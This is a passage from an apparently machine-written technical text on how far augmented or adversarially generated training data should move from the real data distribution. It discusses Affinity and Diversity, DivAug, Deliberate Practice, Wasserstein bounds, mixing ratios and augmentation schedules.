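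## How much distribution shift is worth accepting

Filter thresholds and penalty weights limit how far generated examples may move from the real data, and AdaSolver did best at settings in the middle of the range. To find such a setting without trying them all, a designer needs to measure both the harm and the benefit of distribution shift. *Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of each for image augmentations, such as rotating a photograph or blanking out part of it.

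### Affinity and Diversity

Affinity measures distribution shift by its effect on a model that trained only on unaltered images:

$$\text{Affinity}=A(m,D'_{\text{val}})-A(m,D_{\text{val}})$$

Affinity is A(m, D′_val) − A(m, D_val), where A(m, D) is the accuracy of model m on dataset D, D_val is a set of held-out real images, and D′_val contains the same images after augmentation, with their original labels. If the model gets 90% of the originals right and 72% of the augmented versions, Affinity is −18 points. Applying the same augmentation to only half of the images halves the Affinity to −9 points.

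Unlike KL divergence, Affinity stays the same when a shift in the data doesn't affect the model's answers. In an artificial test with two clusters of points, moving the points parallel to the boundary between the classes changed the KL divergence but not the Affinity.

Diversity is the final training loss of a model trained on the augmented images. Many different versions of each image are harder to fit than a few similar ones, so more variety leads to a higher loss.

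Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. Neither Affinity nor Diversity predicted accuracy well alone. Among augmentations with the same Diversity, those with higher Affinity did better, and among those with the same Affinity, more Diversity generally helped.

Some very unrealistic augmentations worked well. Rotating half of the CIFAR-10 images by 45 degrees had an Affinity below −15 points, as did blanking out a 16-by-16-pixel square in images 32 pixels wide. Both raised accuracy by more than 2 points over the 89.7% the model reached without augmentation. A discriminator would easily learn to reject photographs with a blank square.

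The team also rotated between 10% and 90% of the images by 60 degrees. As that share grew, affinity fell linearly, while accuracy peaked in the middle of the range.

Augmentation helped only when it gave the model new images throughout training. When the team altered each image once and trained on the fixed copies, almost every augmentation lowered accuracy.

### What the two measures miss

Affinity cannot distinguish hard examples from out-of-distribution or invalid ones. If an adversary fools the clean-trained model on every image, its Affinity is the lowest possible, whether it produces short-topped 7s, Tamil characters labelled "7" or 4s that have become 9s.

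Diversity has the same weakness. If an augmentation blanks out every CIFAR-10 image, the loss stays at 2.30, as it does with the grey smudge. That is about the highest loss a well-trained model can end with, so the blank images count as extremely diverse. Their Affinity is about −80 points, because accuracy falls from 90% to 10%.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues warn that an adversary whose only objective is to maximise loss would erase the training images. They note that Adversarial AutoAugment, which chooses image operations to raise the training loss, avoids this by picking from a list of operations already known to be useful.

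Testing people or a much better model on the same altered images would help to separate hard examples from invalid ones. Hard examples should lower the weak model's accuracy far more than that of people or the better model, while invalid examples should lower accuracy for all of them.

### The least realistic augmentation can win

*DivAug* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) selects training images directly for variety. It makes eight randomly altered versions of each image, runs the target model on them, and trains on four whose predictions are far apart. It measures variety as the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. With two classes, predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) score 0.02, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) score 0.32.

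The DivAug paper compares DivAug with three other methods that choose combinations of image operations. AutoAugment searches for combinations that raise accuracy, Fast AutoAugment searches for ones that keep the altered images close to the original distribution, and RandAugment picks at random. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Augmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard cropping, flipping and blanking | 94.7 |
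| RandAugment | 96.1 |
| AutoAugment | 96.3 |
| Fast AutoAugment | 96.4 |
| DivAug | 96.9 |

Of the five methods, DivAug had the lowest Affinity and the best accuracy. RandAugment also had lower Affinity and more variety than AutoAugment and Fast AutoAugment, but it was slightly less accurate than both. The team suggests there may be a sweet spot between Affinity and variety, but five methods are too few to locate it.

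Most of DivAug's gain also came from random variety. With a larger network, standard augmentation reached 96.1%, training on four randomly chosen versions of each image reached 97.7%, and DivAug's selection reached 98.1%. Adversarial AutoAugment also reached 98.1% and scored higher on ImageNet, at 79.4% to DivAug's 78.0%. Adversarial AutoAugment is missing from the Affinity comparison because its code was not public.

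### Steering an image generator towards uncertainty

Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, train classifiers entirely on pictures from a text-to-image model. Their method, Deliberate Practice, steers the generator towards pictures that the classifier is unsure about. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

$$H(x)=-\sum_k f_k(x)\log f_k(x)$$

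where f_k(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class k. In principle, the steered generator multiplies the usual probability of each picture by e^(ωH), where ω sets the strength of the guidance. This has the same form as the best distribution for an adversary with a KL penalty, with entropy in place of loss and ω in place of 1/β.

Training the generator to maximise the classifier's entropy instead of its loss changes which bad examples it produces. Suppose a 4 has been altered so much that it is now a 9, and a good digit classifier assigns 98% to "9" and 2% to "4". The loss on the label "4" is 3.91, but the entropy is only 0.10, so the generator gets little reward for such pictures. A short-topped 7 that the classifier rates as 80% likely to be a 1 and 20% likely to be a 7 has an entropy of 0.50. A grey smudge has an entropy of 2.30, the highest possible with ten classes. Maximising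 entropy therefore discourages pictures that the classifier confidently assigns to a different class from their label, but still rewards pictures with no right answer.

The classifier first trains on pictures generated without guidance. Whenever its accuracy on a small set of real photographs stops improving, the system generates new pictures guided by the classifier's current uncertainty and adds them to the dataset. Early pictures of school buses had odd colours, and later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints.

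### Why hard examples save data

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also analyse a simplified case mathematically. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions, and a flat boundary through the centre separates two classes. A linear classifier trains only on hard examples, which are those closest to an estimate of that boundary. The researchers derive its test error in the limit where the numbers of examples and dimensions grow together. Training only on hard examples gives higher accuracy for the same number of examples, but accuracy falls if the selection becomes too narrow.

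The gain comes from examples near the true boundary, which are more likely to reveal the classifier's errors. Suppose the classifier's boundary is tilted 9 degrees from the true one. The two disagree on 9/180 of all points, so a random example has a 5% chance of revealing the error. Among the tenth of points closest to the true boundary, they disagree on about 35%, so each of those examples is about seven times as likely to reveal it.

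In the same calculation, if the labelling boundary is tilted by 9 degrees, 5% of all labels are wrong, but 35% are wrong in the hardest tenth of examples. A designer should therefore be much surer of the labels before favouring hard examples than before favouring easy ones. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) compares rules that keep easy examples with rules that keep hard ones, for a perfect generator and for one whose labelling is 9 degrees off.

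Guidance greatly reduced the number of pictures needed in the experiments. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 640,000 pictures from Deliberate Practice gave 47.9% accuracy on real photographs, compared with 45.6% from 13 million unguided pictures. With 100 classes, the team reports a 7.5-fold saving, but its detailed results suggest a larger one, since 128,000 guided pictures gave 62.7% and 4 million unguided ones gave 62.3%. A guided picture takes 1.82 times as long to generate as an unguided one, which offsets only a small part of the saving. Adding unguided pictures in stages worked no better than generating them all at the start, so the gain comes from the guidance rather than the timing.

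### When guidance is too strong

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues varied the guidance strength on the 100-class task while keeping the final number of pictures the same. The table gives percentage accuracy on two sets of real photographs. The team used the first set to decide when to add pictures and kept the second for testing.

| Guidance ω | Validation photographs | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|
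| 0 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| 0.03 | 66.7 | 68.0 |
| 0.05 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| 0.07 | 66.9 | 68.7 |

The decline at 0.07 is small, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs. But the team saw the same pattern when it generated a large pool of ordinary pictures and kept the 130,000 with the highest entropy. Accuracy rose as the pool grew, then fell once the selection became too extreme. The team suspects that the extreme selections contain harmful outliers, which would be consistent with the grey smudge's high entropy.

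Version 1.5 of the text-to-image model was the best generator, giving 59.2% accuracy without guidance, while the newer XL version gave 52.8%. The team attributes this to less variety in the newer models' pictures.

### Which distribution the data should stay near

The value of shifted data depends on the inputs the model will receive in use. The table compares the percentage accuracy of two 100-class classifiers, one trained on 130,000 real photographs and the other on 1.9 million pictures from Deliberate Practice.

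| Test images | Trained on real photographs | Trained with Deliberate Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 88.5 | 74.3 |
| A newer set of similar photographs | 76.4 | 66.3 |
| Photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them | 33.5 | 25.9 |
| Sketches | 37.1 | 52.0 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 60.8 | 76.6 |

Classifiers trained on real photographs did much better on other photographs, while those trained on synthetic pictures did much better on drawings. Guidance seems to explain part of this difference, but the text-to-image model was probably also trained on many drawings. With the same type of classifier and length of training, 3.1 million pictures from Deliberate Practice beat 4 million unguided ones by 6.6 points on ordinary photographs, 9.3 on sketches and 10.4 on other renditions.

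*How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) finds a similar pattern with simpler changes. Training on one augmented version of each image improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images corrupted by noise, blur and similar damage more than adding almost any number of unaltered images did. With enough images, even replacing each one with a fixed altered copy could help on shifted test data, although fixed copies usually lowered accuracy on unshifted test data in the experiments on Affinity.

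### A bound that favours leaving the training data

The theory behind AdaSolver also depends on the test distribution. Write p for the training distribution, q for the augmented one, p_test for the distribution in use, and W for the Wasserstein distance. Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{test loss}\;\le\;\text{loss on augmented data}+W(q,p_{\text{test}})+2R_q+\Omega$$

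R_q measures how easily the network could fit random labels on the augmented data, and Ω shrinks as the number of examples grows. It matters how close the augmented data are to the test data, but their distance from the training data is not one of the terms.

According to Liu and colleagues, augmentation is sure to reduce the sum of the last three terms if it cuts the distance to the test data to a third or less. But distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Therefore

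$$W(p,q)\;\ge\;W(p,p_{\text{test}})-W(q,p_{\text{test}})\;\ge\;\tfrac23\,W(p,p_{\text{test}})$$

To meet the condition, the augmented data must be at least two thirds as far from the training data as the test data is. A strict filter trained to recognise the training data prevents this.

In the earlier worked example, the training data follow N(0,1) and the adversary produces N(2,1). Suppose the deployed model's inputs follow N(3,1). The mean of the training data is then 3 units from the mean of those inputs, and the mean of the adversary's examples is 1 unit away. The table shows how different discriminator filters affect the adversary's examples.

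| Filter | Examples kept | Average x of those kept | Distance from test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Compares with training data, τ = 0.1 | 54% | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Compares with training data, τ = 0.5 | 16% | 0.47 | 2.53 |
| Compares with test data, τ = 0.5 | 31% | 3.14 | 0.40 |

Filtering adversarial examples to resemble the training data removes most of their benefit, even with a perfect discriminator. The same kind of filter helps when the discriminator's "real" examples come from the test distribution.

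Adversarial data needs to move away from the training data and toward the test data. Data from N(−2,1) would also be 2 units from the training data, but 5 units from the test data.

The one-third condition itself rests on a doubtful step. The proof pairs each original problem with its augmented version, which should produce the distance W(p, q), but its last line has W(q, p_test) instead. With W(p, q), the condition for a guaranteed gain becomes

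$$W(q,p_{\text{test}})+2\,W(p,q)\;\le\;W(p,p_{\text{test}})$$

By the triangle inequality, no augmentation that moves the data can satisfy this condition. The proof therefore does not guarantee a gain, though augmentation may still help. The bound on test loss does not depend on this step, and neither does the more general point that getting closer to the test data by any amount requires moving at least that far from the training data.

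AdaSolver's success is hard to explain with this bound, because deleting small parts of a problem should not bring it much closer to far larger ones. Nobody reports the distances, however, and the network's internal features may not reflect size much. AdaSolver's network finished training with a higher validation loss than the ordinary network on problems like those in training, but it solved larger problems faster. Choosing between the two by validation loss would therefore have favored the network that was slower on larger problems.

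### When to filter towards the training data

Filtering generated examples to keep them close to the training data makes most sense when the model will be used on the same kind of data. For example, training on Volpi and colleagues' unfiltered copies lowered accuracy on the postal digits, which look much like the training digits. Filtering is also reasonable when examples far from the training data tend to be invalid and the designer has no better way to check them.

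Keeping generated examples in distribution is a poor choice when the conditions of use differ from the training data in ways that matter. It is also a poor choice when an attacker will choose the inputs, because on-manifold training did not make classifiers robust to small pixel changes.

A designer who can collect examples from the conditions where the model will be used can train the discriminator on those instead. The examples don't need labels, but a few dozen aren't enough, because the discriminator could memorise them. Without such examples, it is safer to check validity directly, with a solver, a program or a person, and keep valid examples even if they are unusual.

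### Mixing ratios

Designers rarely train on shifted data alone. If a share m of the training examples comes from the adversary's distribution q and the rest from the real distribution p, the training distribution is (1 − m)p + mq, and its Wasserstein distance from p is exactly m times the distance between q and p. AdaSolver takes a sixth of its training decisions from masked problems. At that ratio, an adversarial distribution 2 units from the real data shifts the mixture by a third of a unit.

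Such a small share would probably help more than the bound suggests. The bound implies little benefit because the mix would still be 2.67 units from test data at N(3,1), but a flexible network can learn from a minority of examples how to handle x = 3 without changing its answers near x = 0.

Mixing the adversary's examples with real data also dilutes errors. If the adversary's examples make up a sixth of the training data and 30% of them are invalid, those invalid examples are 5% of the total. Every kind of real example keeps at least five sixths of its original frequency.

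A suitable ratio can even correct a bias that no filter on single examples would catch. In the example of the car and the invisible ice, 5% of real roads were icy but 50% of the curriculum's were, so the agent learned always to drive slowly. If only a sixth of the training roads come from the curriculum, 12.5% are icy. When the car hasn't skidded, the chance of ice is then 3%, and driving fast earns 8.2 on average, compared with 5 for driving slowly. The agent would again drive fast unless it had skidded. This remains true until the curriculum supplies just over half of the roads.

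The best mixing ratio varies between tasks, so designers usually have to find it by experiment. The rotation test varied the share of altered images, and a middling share worked best. The exact ratio matters less in some systems. When Askari-Hemmat and colleagues made each new picture twice as likely to enter a training batch as an old one, accuracy was 68.01% instead of 68.04%.

A designer whose system will be used under several different conditions may prefer a generator whose distribution shift is easy to adjust. SAGE allows this by blending its realistic and aggressive networks.

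### Schedules

The amount of shift can also vary during training. Turning every CIFAR-10 image upside down throughout training lowered accuracy by almost 50%. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did this only for the first third of training and then switched to unaltered images, accuracy ended higher than without augmentation.

Mirroring every image from left to right and then stopping worked better than mirroring a random half throughout. The team points out that the unaltered images were new to the model when the mirroring stopped, so the gain came from added variety as well as recovery from distribution shift.

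These results somewhat overstate the benefit, because the team tried several points for stopping augmentation and reported the best. For some augmentations, the earliest point tested was best, so leaving them out might have worked just as well. Some of the best augmentations did slightly better when used until the end of training. All the tests used ordinary images, so they do not show whether finishing training on unaltered data would undo robustness to unusual images.

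Other systems increase the shift during training. The images DivAug chose moved slightly further from the originals over time, and SAGE gradually made its attackers more frequent and aggressive. This suits a model that has already learned from the earlier examples, but it requires an adversary that keeps learning. When Liu and colleagues froze AdaSolver's adversary after five steps of adversarial training, the average time on set covering problems twice the size of those in training rose from 74 to 93 seconds.

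Examples can also become harder for a classifier as it trains. In Deliberate Practice, the classifier made more mistakes on new pictures when they entered the dataset than it would have made on them earlier in training. Its weaknesses had changed, so a set of hard pictures chosen at the start would have missed some of them.

A designer could combine the two kinds of schedule by raising the difficulty as the model improves, then finishing with examples like those expected in deployment. If the model must withstand attacks, the last phase should still include adversarial examples, and the designer should retest robustness afterward.
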